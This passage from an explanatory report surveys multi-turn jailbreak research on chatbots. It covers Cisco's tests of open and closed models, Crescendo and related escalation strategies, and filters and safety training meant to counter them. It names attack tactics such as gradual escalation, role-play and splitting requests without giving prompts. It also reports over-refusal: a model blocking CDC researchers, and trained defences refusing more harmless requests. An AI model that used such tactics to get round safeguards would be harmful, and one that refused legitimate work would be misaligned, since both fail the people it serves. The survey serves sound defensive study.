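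The study is also known for its collection of 537 successful conversations, a figure sometimes easy to mistake for the number of attempts. The percentages in the table imply 685 successes on 960 tasks. The published collection is smaller because the researchers removed sensitive material, including much of the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity content.

About 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench tasks needed more than one turn. This suggests that conversation mattered, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the human attackers could also think about each refusal, try another tactic and adjust how random the model's replies were. Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating the results as a direct comparison between people and programs.

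The time limit makes the human success rates conservative in one respect. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, while someone with a single goal could spend all week trying. But more time doesn't always lead to success. The same team spent 240 hours trying to recover specialised biological knowledge that developers had tried to erase from a model, with no time limit per question. Their success rate was lower than against any of the four defences, perhaps because none of them had technical experience in biosecurity.

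### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

In November 2025, Cisco tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent each model 1,024 single prompts and ran conversations that averaged five to ten turns. In the conversations, they pursued 96 prohibited goals using five strategies: Crescendo, role-play, splitting a request into parts, ambiguous wording, and reframing a request after a refusal.

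| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Multi-turn rate divided by single-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

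Chang and colleagues describe the increase as "2× to 10×", but in their own figures it ranges from 1.7× to 8.5×. Even so, every model did worse in the multi-turn test, most of them much worse.

Success rates depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over the eight models, the five strategies had success rates between 61.7% and 65.7%, with Crescendo at 63.7%. Crescendo's success rate ranged from 23.9% against Gemma to 92.7% against Mistral.

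Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety, but the model's size may also explain it. This version of Gemma has only about a billion parameters, while the Llama model has 70 billion. A very small model may lose track of a long conversation or fail to write a useful answer, and a judge would count either as a failed attack. Gemma was also more vulnerable to single prompts than four of the other models, which doesn't suggest it was unusually good at recognising harmful requests.

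The judging is also weak, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the attacking messages and decided whether they had succeeded. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge can err in both directions. Foot-In-The-Door lost most of its measured success when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, which is good reason to doubt a success rate that relies on a single weak judge.

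The sample size is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all models, or about 12 for each combination of model and strategy. Yet they report a success rate of 94.78% for one combination, which requires at least 115 attempts. Either they ran roughly 499 conversations per model, or they counted several attempts within each conversation. They don't give margins of error, so it's hard to tell whether the smaller differences are meaningful.

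### Fifteen closed models

Cisco repeated the exercise in May 2026 with 15 closed models, which users can reach only through the developers' services. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. They describe the results as measurements of the models themselves, without the system prompts, content filters and other controls of a finished product.

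Single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
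| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | +12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

The multi-turn rates for the other five models, three from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, were between 12.2% and 13.5%.

Amazon's three Nova models were exceptions to the pattern. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn success rate of all 15 models, at 7.89%, even though 34.05% of the single prompts succeeded against it. This suggests that extra turns don't always help an attacker.

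The most likely explanation is that the two tests differ in more than the number of turns. Cisco drew the single prompts from one collection and ran the conversations with another set of goals and tactics. Many of the single prompts used tricks such as impersonation or instructions disguised as a system prompt. Nova 2 Lite may be vulnerable to those tricks but reasonably good at refusing a request that develops over a conversation. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't measure the effect of adding turns, because Cisco didn't pursue the same goals in both tests.

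An attacker can choose single prompts, so Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn attack success rate doesn't make it the safest of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 looks considerably stronger when each model is judged by the higher of its two rates, which is 11.2% for Opus 4.5 and 34.1% for Nova 2 Lite.

The two rows for Grok are more informative about cause because they compare the same model with reasoning mode on and off. In reasoning mode, the model works through a problem before it answers. Turning it on lowered the multi-turn success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. The model may have been more likely to notice where a conversation was heading, but Conley and Chang didn't test why the rate fell. Someone who uses a product built on Grok may be unable to tell which setting the developer chose.

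Across all models, Crescendo succeeded least often of the five strategies (20.0%) and role-play most often (29.9%). Role-play had come last in the November test. The ranking seems to depend on the models and on how well the attacking program carries out each strategy, so neither test shows that one strategy is generally the strongest.

### Counting attacks or counting conversations

Cisco's multi-turn rate in May is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations in which an attack succeeded. Conley and Chang counted each of the 6,986 attacks separately, and the 1,456 conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each.

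Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.2% of the time, but this rate is compatible with very different shares of conversations containing a successful attack. The share would be about 11% if successes occurred only in conversations where every attack succeeded, about 43% if the attacks were independent, and about 54% if no conversation contained more than one success.

The grouping also affects the margin of error. Conley and Chang use the standard approximation, in which the 95% margin for a rate p measured over N trials is

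1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

Each model faced about 466 attacks on average, so GPT-5.4's attack success rate of 24.7% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.9 points. That margin is correct only if the attacks are independent, and attacks within one conversation probably aren't. If all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only about 97 trials per model, and the margin would grow to 8.6 points.

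The real margin is probably between the two. At that width, the results don't establish that GPT-5.4 is more vulnerable than GPT-5.2, or how the Claude models rank. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large for the margin to explain.

### Cisco's interest in the results

Cisco sells protection against the weaknesses it reports. It ran the November test with AI Validation, part of its AI Defense product, and the resulting paper recommends third-party guardrails and "AI security solutions". The May findings feed into AI Defense, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

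That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but it doesn't make Cisco's figures wrong, and some of them, such as Nova 2 Lite's, are awkward for a simple sales pitch. In an independent test, Zhang and colleagues measured a 24.1% success rate for Crescendo against GPT-5, close to Cisco's 23.5% for all strategies against GPT-5.2. The match may be a coincidence, since the models, tasks and judges were different, but the two results are at least of the same order.

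Cisco's explanation for the differences between developers has less support. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Conley and Chang found that companies that publicly emphasise their models' power had the largest gaps between single-turn and multi-turn rates, while companies that emphasise safety had smaller ones. Five companies are a very small sample. xAI's Grok also had a gap of 54 points with reasoning off and 19 with it on, though the company's priorities were presumably the same in both cases.

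### Biological weapons and a borrowed 88%

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that Cisco had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and obtained information about biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, described conversations that gradually steered around the restrictions within five turns. Its headline also said that attack success rates had "hit 88%".

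The Next Web's article gives a range of 8% to 88% for 15 models from five companies, which matches Cisco's general test in May. The 88% is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, over a mixture of subjects. A reader would naturally take it as the success rate for attempts to get information about biological weapons, but Grok wasn't one of the three chatbots in the biological tests, and The Next Web reported no success rate for those tests.

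The biological result is still important because even one dangerous answer can do harm, however low the average success rate. But without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the researchers succeeded on the first try or after a hundred failures. The severity of the answer also matters, since a model can discuss a biological weapon without explaining how to make one.

The Next Web also reported that during a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens. An attack success rate doesn't count wrongly refused requests like these. A developer could reduce the rate to zero by making the model refuse every question about biology, so evaluations should also measure wrongful refusals.

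### Results from developers and governments

Developers run multi-turn tests before they release a model, and their published summaries often compare the new model with the previous one. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", which suggests that the improvement in Astra's refusals extends beyond single prompts. OpenAI based the comparison on offline tests and on attacks by internal and external testers.

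Anthropic found less change. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations, and better on new multi-turn tests about elections. Claude Mythos 5.1 also did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. As in Cisco's test, a model's results on single prompts didn't predict its results in conversation.

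Such comparisons help track one company's progress, because the company can keep its tests similar across models. They don't show whether Astra is more resistant than Opus 5. "About as well as Mythos 5" could describe a rate of 1% or 20%. Conley and Chang propose that developers publish success rates for each attack strategy with every release, which would help if the developers also agreed on tasks, judges and numbers of attempts.

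Government investigators have less reason to favour a particular product. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. The investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. This is good evidence that the platforms' protections could still fail in 2026, but a single well-chosen prompt might have been enough, so it isn't evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks in particular.

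### Multi-turn tests from 2024 to 2026

Of these tests, only the one in the first row of the table clearly involved a public chatbot with an active output filter, and it covered just ten tasks.

| Date | Target | Filters | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini, with Crescendo by hand | On | Up to four per task | Model complied on 10 of 10 tasks; filter intervened on 2 |
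| April 2024 | GPT-4, with automated Crescendo | Tool treated any intervention as a refusal and tried again | Ten runs per task | 56.2% of runs; 98% of tasks at least once |
| 2024 | Four defences, with human attackers | Off | Up to three people per task, 30 minutes each | 51.7% to 87.9% of tasks |
| October 2024 | Eight unnamed models, with Deceptive Delight | Off | 25 per topic and model, each counted separately | 64.6% of attempts |
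| November 2025 | Eight open-weight models | None added | Five strategies per goal | 25.9% to 92.8%, depending on the model |
| May 2026 | 15 closed models | None added | About 4.8 attacks per conversation, each counted separately | 7.9% to 88.3% of attacks, depending on the model |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on biological weapons | Not reported | Not reported | Succeeded within five turns; no rate reported |

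## Filters that read the whole conversation

Several companies and research groups have built filters that take earlier turns into account. Microsoft described two additions to its defences when it announced Crescendo in April 2024.

One was a multi-turn prompt filter, which checks each new message together with the conversation before it. Microsoft found that giving its existing detectors more of the conversation, without otherwise improving them, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". It published no figures for the size of the effect.

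The other, AI Watchdog, is a separate model that Microsoft trained on examples of attacks. Microsoft argued that malicious instructions in a chat don't influence a separate system. That seems too optimistic, because an innocent-looking history could mislead the watchdog as well as the chatbot.

The multi-turn filter is hard to find in what Microsoft now offers developers. Microsoft says Prompt Shields, its current jailbreak detector, covers four kinds of attack in user messages: attempts to change the system's rules, invented dialogues, role-play and encoded text. The list doesn't include gradual escalation. Microsoft updated its own Copilot assistants against Crescendo in 2024, and they may have broader protection.

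Microsoft also runs a separate process called abuse monitoring. It samples prompts and replies that the classifiers have flagged or that seem to belong to an abusive pattern of use. A language model usually reviews the sample, and Microsoft employees may review cases where the automated review has low confidence. This process could detect an escalating conversation, but only if the conversation is sampled.

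### Rereading the full history

The simplest conversation-level filter joins all the messages into one text and gives it to a classifier. The classifier can then use the earlier messages to identify "those two" in a question about the detective novel.

This gets expensive in long conversations. Most language models compare every token with every other token, so a text of N tokens needs about N² comparisons in each layer of the network. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, give the example of 24 messages with 256 tokens each:

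(24 × 256)² = 6,144² ≈ 37.7 million

Processing the same messages separately would take 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons. A filter that reads the whole conversation also has to reprocess the history whenever a new message arrives, unless it stores its earlier calculations.

A longer input doesn't help if the classifier is bad at using it. Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler tested Llama 3.3 70B as a detector. It caught 36.2% of jailbreaks when it received only the last four messages, and 37.0% when it analysed the full conversation from three angles and they took the majority verdict. The false positive rates were 3.4% and 3.2% respectively. The instructions differed as well as the amount of text, so this isn't a clean test of context, but Llama was clearly still a poor detector when it had the full history.

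### When more history makes detection worse

A September 2026 study, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that works from a model's gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a result would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The detector, GradSafe, adds the word "Sure" after a prompt and calculates the gradient for that continuation. Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. GradSafe therefore scores a prompt by the angle between its gradient g and a reference direction u, taken from known unsafe prompts:

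score = (g · u) / (|g| |u|)

The researchers applied GradSafe to one user message at a time, several consecutive messages together, and all of them at once. When they scored a conversation in parts, they used the highest score from any part. The attacks were 537 conversations by human red-teamers and 149 successful automated Crescendo conversations. For comparison, they used 2,000 chats from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

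They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
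| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding messages made human attacks harder to detect. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the gradient away from the unsafe direction. But on Qwen the full history gave the best result, so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

The detector does worse than guessing on Crescendo when it combines several messages. The attackers' messages looked more innocent than those of ordinary users, who are sometimes upset, blunt or curious about alarming things. GradSafe also never received the chatbot's replies, where the harmful text in a Crescendo conversation usually appears. The study is therefore strong evidence against judging Crescendo from user messages alone, but much weaker evidence against filters that read both sides of the conversation.

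The choice of harmless conversations mattered even more. Against 183 polite synthetic chats about cooking, travel and similar subjects, the three-message version had an AUC of 0.98. At its best threshold, it wrongly flagged 8.7% of these chats. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations. A few of those contained jailbreak attempts, but a product that blocked that many real conversations would drive its users away.

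### Summarising each message first

The Zscaler detector avoids comparing every word in a conversation with every other. It works in two stages:

1. A small language model processes each message separately and turns it into a summary of 768 numbers. It also keeps a representation of the individual words.
2. A second network compares the summaries, along with their order and who wrote each message. It can also look back at particular words, and then estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

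Much of the filter's accuracy comes from comparing messages with each other. When Hu, Salih and colleagues replaced the second network with a plain average of the summaries, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%.

To limit computation, the detector uses only the 24 most recent messages and at most 256 tokens of each. It can therefore miss the start of a long conversation or the end of a long reply.

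Hu, Salih and colleagues tested it on 14,038 conversations, 8,182 safe and 5,856 jailbreaks. Most of the safe ones came from public collections such as WildChat and ShareGPT, and the jailbreaks came from published research collections. The team added synthetic conversations to both groups, including harmless ones that gradually become more complex, as an attack might. They also removed conversations that overlapped with the detector's 98,626 training examples.

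They summarise the result with F1, which combines two measures. Recall R is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision P is the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector that flagged every conversation in this test would have 100% recall but only 41.7% precision, giving an F1 of 0.59.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Reported F1 | False positive rate |
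|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.9394 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.8691 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 0.7682 | 4.3% |

Zscaler's reported F1 score is 0.07 higher than Opus 4.7's, with half the false positive rate. But the two F1 scores don't seem to measure the same thing. Opus 4.7's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.84, while its reported score of 0.8691 matches the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising jailbreaks and one for recognising safe conversations. On the same measure, Zscaler leads by about 0.10 for jailbreaks alone, or 0.08 for the average of both, so the published figure understates its lead.

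The test also favours the Zscaler detector because its training and test data draw on the same public chat collections and include many of the same attack strategies. Hu, Salih and colleagues nevertheless call the evaluation "out-of-distribution", meaning that the test data differ in kind from the training data. Opus 4.7 is a general-purpose model that apparently had no special training for this task. The result shows that a small specialised detector can beat a large general model on familiar kinds of attack, but it doesn't show how well the detector would perform on a new kind.

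### Keeping a running estimate of risk

A filter can also keep a short record of the conversation and update it at each turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes tracking how far the subject has drifted, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model's refusals are getting softer. *THRD* (2026) has a language model score each request from 1 to 5 and combines the scores over time. In one version, the model has to consider both a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the request before scoring it.

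Simply adding up the scores penalises long conversations. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this by subtracting what a typical harmless message would score. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use it to detect multi-turn jailbreaks. They convert each risk score r into log-odds, Λ = ln(r / (1 − r)), and update a running sum G:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The sum can't fall below zero, so an hour of innocent chat can't offset suspicious messages that come later.

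The five questions about the stolen necklace show how this works. If a typical harmless message scores 0.10, κ is about −2.20.

| Question | Risk score | Log-odds minus κ | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at the hotel? | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Who was at dinner? | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Could the others open the safe? | 0.30 | 1.35 | 2.16 |
| Where were those two? | 0.35 | 1.58 | 3.74 |
| Is the colonel's story true? | 0.40 | 1.79 | 5.53 |

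If the alarm is set at 5, the filter stops the conversation at the fifth question, before the chatbot clears the colonel. The reader who sends twenty messages about soup and architecture keeps a score of zero. Someone who asks only whether the colonel is lying reaches 1.79 and gets an answer.

Like any formula based only on the scores, the running sum can't reflect whether the questions concern the same book unless the scores depend on the earlier text. In SafeDream, Yan and colleagues calculate each score from the internal state of a model that has processed the whole conversation so far. The running sum takes almost no computation, but producing good scores for it can take as much as rereading the history.

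*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a filter that needs less computation because it searches for suspicious wording instead of using a language model. It scores each conversation by combining the highest risk so far, how persistently risky messages appear, and how many categories of risk they cover. In a test on 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8% of the 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless chats. But the attacks came from a collection of adversarial prompts, which probably contain more telltale wording than Crescendo messages do.

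BioShield, a filter for chatbots used in biological research, combines a running score with a judgement about the user's intention. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BioShield*, calculate the risk at turn t as

Rₜ = αSₜ + β(Sₜ₋ₖ + … + Sₜ₋₁) + λIₜ

S is a harm score from 1 to 5 for each message, and I is 1 if a language model classifies the intention as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The sum in brackets covers the last k turns, and α, β and λ set the weight of each part. If the risk is too high, a model rewrites the message to remove dangerous details and the filter checks the new version. If the risk is still too high after a fixed number of attempts, the filter refuses.

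Das and colleagues report that multi-turn attacks still succeeded 22.7% of the time with this filter. They don't give the success rate without it, so we can't tell how much it helped. The filter would have stopped about three quarters of the otherwise successful attacks if that rate were 90%, but only about a tenth if it were 25%. The results are preliminary, and the part that checks replies was only partly working.

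BioShield could also be slow. Each message needs at least two language model calls before the chatbot can start its answer. The planned check on the reply adds two more, and every rewrite adds further calls.

### A guarantee and its conditions

A running score needs a threshold, and developers often choose one by trial and error. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) propose a method that guarantees a chosen share of attacks will be stopped in time. The developer collects n attack conversations and marks the turn at which each one first obtains prohibited content. If γ is the share of attacks to stop, the developer picks the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of the collected attacks before that content reaches the user. With 99 attacks and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop at least 95 of them. A new attack of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance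 of success.

The guarantee holds for any way of calculating the score, as long as the new attack and the collected ones are like random draws from the same pool. A developer can arrange this in a test by hiring red teams at random. Outside the test, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who studies the filter and invents a new method, because the new attack doesn't come from that pool.

The 5% also applies to one conversation, so ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 40% chance of at least one success.

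The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem point out that a filter could meet any target by ending every conversation before the first reply. The number of harmless conversations a filter stops depends on how well its score separates them from attacks. Their scores combine existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how unusual a conversation is, and filters using these scores wrongly refused fewer harmless conversations than filters using the classifiers alone.

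### Judging each reply with what led to it

Anthropic replaced its separate input and output filters with a single "exchange classifier." It checks the user's message, then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it, so it can stop a reply partway through. It stores its calculations for the earlier text so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new piece of the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic compared the new system with the old pair of classifiers. Red-teamers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the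 new one.

The drop is promising, but with so few vulnerabilities it could be chance. The time needed to find them also suggests that the new system is harder to break. Strategies that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find on the old system, while the only one found on the new system took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model had to check every reply. Anthropic then looked for a way to use the larger model only when a conversation seemed suspicious.

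### A million conversations and 100 attacks

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a million conversations include 100 attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It raises

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take a person more than 330 hours. Blocking every flagged conversation would turn away about 105 innocent users for each attacker.

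In general, if a is the share of conversations that are attacks, R is the detector's recall and f is its false positive rate, its precision is

P = aR / (aR + (1 − a)f)

The Zscaler detector's precision was 95.9% in a test where 42% of the conversations were attacks. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision in the million conversations would be about 0.3%. Any detector's precision falls when attacks become rarer, so an F1 score from a balanced test is a poor guide to how many alarms would be correct in a real product.

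A lightweight first check followed by a stronger one can reduce both computation and false alarms. Suppose a million conversations include 100 attacks, and the first check flags 98 of the attacks and 5% of the harmless conversations, or 49,995. The stronger check then reads about 50,000 conversations instead of a million. If it recognises 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations it reads, it raises about 500 false alarms. At the same rate, it would raise 9,999 if it read every conversation.

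The first check can wrongly flag many conversations because it doesn't refuse anything, but any attack it misses never reaches the second check. The 1% is also probably too low, since the harmless conversations that reach the second check already looked suspicious. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms.

### Anthropic's two-stage filter

In Anthropic's first version of this design, a small language model checked everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The small model still accounted for about 77% of the system's cost, because it had to process every conversation.

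The production version replaces it with a linear probe, which uses numbers that Claude has already calculated while writing its reply. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no extra computation. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines both:

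z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining an external classifier with the probe helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The classifier uses only the text, while the probe uses Claude's internal representation of it.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
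| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the company's first published version, from 2025, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of queries.

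At that rate, the system would refuse about 500 queries in a million. But a conversation usually contains several queries. If the average were ten and the errors were independent, the system would interrupt about 0.5% of conversations, or 5,000 in a million. This is one reason to check whether false positive rates are per message or per conversation before comparing two filters.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. The earlier version with two language models had also passed this test in Anthropic's bounty programme. Experts outside the programme then broke it with substantial effort and automated tools, and the same could happen to the production system.

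The published results don't separate multi-turn attacks from single prompts, so they don't show how well the filter stops Crescendo. The filter also covers only a few kinds of weapon. That narrow scope probably helps keep the refusal rate low, because most people never ask a chatbot about anything close to these subjects. A filter for everything a chatbot might refuse would have many more chances to make a mistake.

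### Raising the alarm in time

A detector can classify a finished conversation correctly and still be too late to prevent harm. In an escalating attack, each reply may give the user part of what they want, so if the detector only flags the last turn, the user may already have most of the information. With agents, a single reply can start an action that nobody can undo, such as running code or sending data to another service.

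Yan and colleagues measure timing by the detection lead:

lead = c − d

A detector's lead is the number of turns by which its alarm precedes the model's first harmful reply. SafeDream checks each message before the model answers it, so it can stop the harmful reply even with a lead of zero. On three collections of multi-turn attacks, its average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns. Five detectors that judge each turn separately were between 0.07 and 0.89 turns late on average.

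SafeDream gets much of its lead from a simulation. When the running sum is high but still below the alarm level, a small network predicts how the sum would change over the next three turns, eight times with typical attack messages and eight times with harmless ones. If the attack messages would raise the sum much more than the harmless ones, SafeDream raises the alarm early. The simulation runs only in these doubtful cases and adds less than a tenth of a second. But it estimates what would happen if the user attacked, rather than whether the user intends to, so it could flag an innocent person whose conversation happens to be useful to an attacker.

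SafeDream wrongly flagged between 6.6% and 8.0% of harmless conversations, which would be at least 66,000 false alarms in the example with a million conversations. The rate in ordinary traffic might be lower, because Yan and colleagues chose harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, though, because an early alarm has less evidence behind it. After the second question about the necklace, for example, nothing yet distinguishes someone trying to extract the ending from someone enjoying the book.

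Developers also have to choose whether to check before or after the model writes a reply, and Conf-Guard can do either. Checking before avoids generating a reply that nobody will receive. Checking afterwards gives the filter more evidence, but the product has to withhold every reply until the check is finished.

Hu, Salih and colleagues define early detection for the Zscaler detector as the first turn at which the estimated risk crosses the threshold, but they report accuracy only for whole conversations. The detector reads everything except the last reply, so its evidence can include an earlier reply that was already harmful. Its recall of 92.1% therefore doesn't show how many attacks it would have stopped in time.

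## Safety training, altered replies and monitoring across conversations

Developers can also train the model to refuse when a conversation turns harmful, which helps even if no filter flags it. Circuit breakers trained on single exchanges did little against Crescendo in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test, so several research groups have trained models on whole conversations.

### Training on conversations

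Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, built a training set called SafeMTData. Its conversations came from their own attack, ActorBreaker (also known as ActorAttack), which asks innocent-sounding questions about people and institutions connected with a prohibited subject. A judge model found the chatbot's first harmful reply, and the researchers replaced it with a refusal. They trained Llama-3-8B on these conversations, mixed with about twice as much ordinary chat.

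| Training conversations | ActorBreaker success | School maths | Coding | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 77.9% | 58.5% | 6.6 |
| 500 | 34% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32% | 73.3% | 52.4% | 6.0 |

Nearly all the protection came from the first 500 conversations. The other 1,180 lowered the attack success rate by only two more points, but reduced maths and coding performance about as much as the first 500 had.

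ActorBreaker produced both the training examples and the test, so these results don't show how the model would handle a different attack. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested one in *X-Teaming*, using several language models to plan a conversation and revise it as it goes. Against a version of Llama-3-8B trained on SafeMTData, ActorBreaker succeeded on 21.4% of tasks and X-Teaming on 91.8%.

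Rahman and colleagues then used X-Teaming to make XGuard-Train, a larger training set of 30,000 conversations. They compared the two sets on Qwen-2.5-7B, using 14,000 of the new conversations.

| Safety data added | X-Teaming success | ActorBreaker success | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 21.4% | 70% |
| SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 33% |
| XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 63% |

Each training set helped mainly against the attack that produced it. XGuard-Train generalized better on Llama-3.1-8B, cutting ActorBreaker's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%. But X-Teaming still succeeded against that model on 52.2% of tasks with its largest budget of attempts. The paper's text gives 22.6% for the same model, probably from a test with a smaller budget.

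Training on SafeMTData seems to have halved Qwen's score on school maths, but its score on a harder maths test rose from 15% to 19%. The training may have disrupted how the model presents its answers more than its ability to calculate.

### Deciding before replying

Refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, such as the "I" or "Sure" in the swear-word experiment, and the rest of the reply is usually consistent with them. If a conversation makes the model likely to start by agreeing, much of the training has no effect.

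Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, put a decision in that position. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and only then its reply. The researchers trained it on five kinds of multi-turn attack, including Crescendo, and an equal number of harmless conversations. They knew which conversations were harmful, so they could reward the model by a simple rule:

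R = 1 if the final decision is correct and a reply follows it; otherwise R = 0

Without the second condition, the model could earn full marks by writing "refuse" and stopping there.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of safe replies across five tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. It rose less on conversations written by human attackers, from 38.0% to 58.5%. A version that used a judge model for the reward reached 71.1% on these conversations.

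The decision seems to matter more than the assessment. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision but kept the assessment, the trained model did worse against the human-written attacks than the original Llama.

The trained model also refused more harmless requests, with the rate rising from 10.0% to 20.4% on one collection of prompts and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. Both collections consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so most users would be refused less often than this. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness "modest", which is a generous description because the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in one test.

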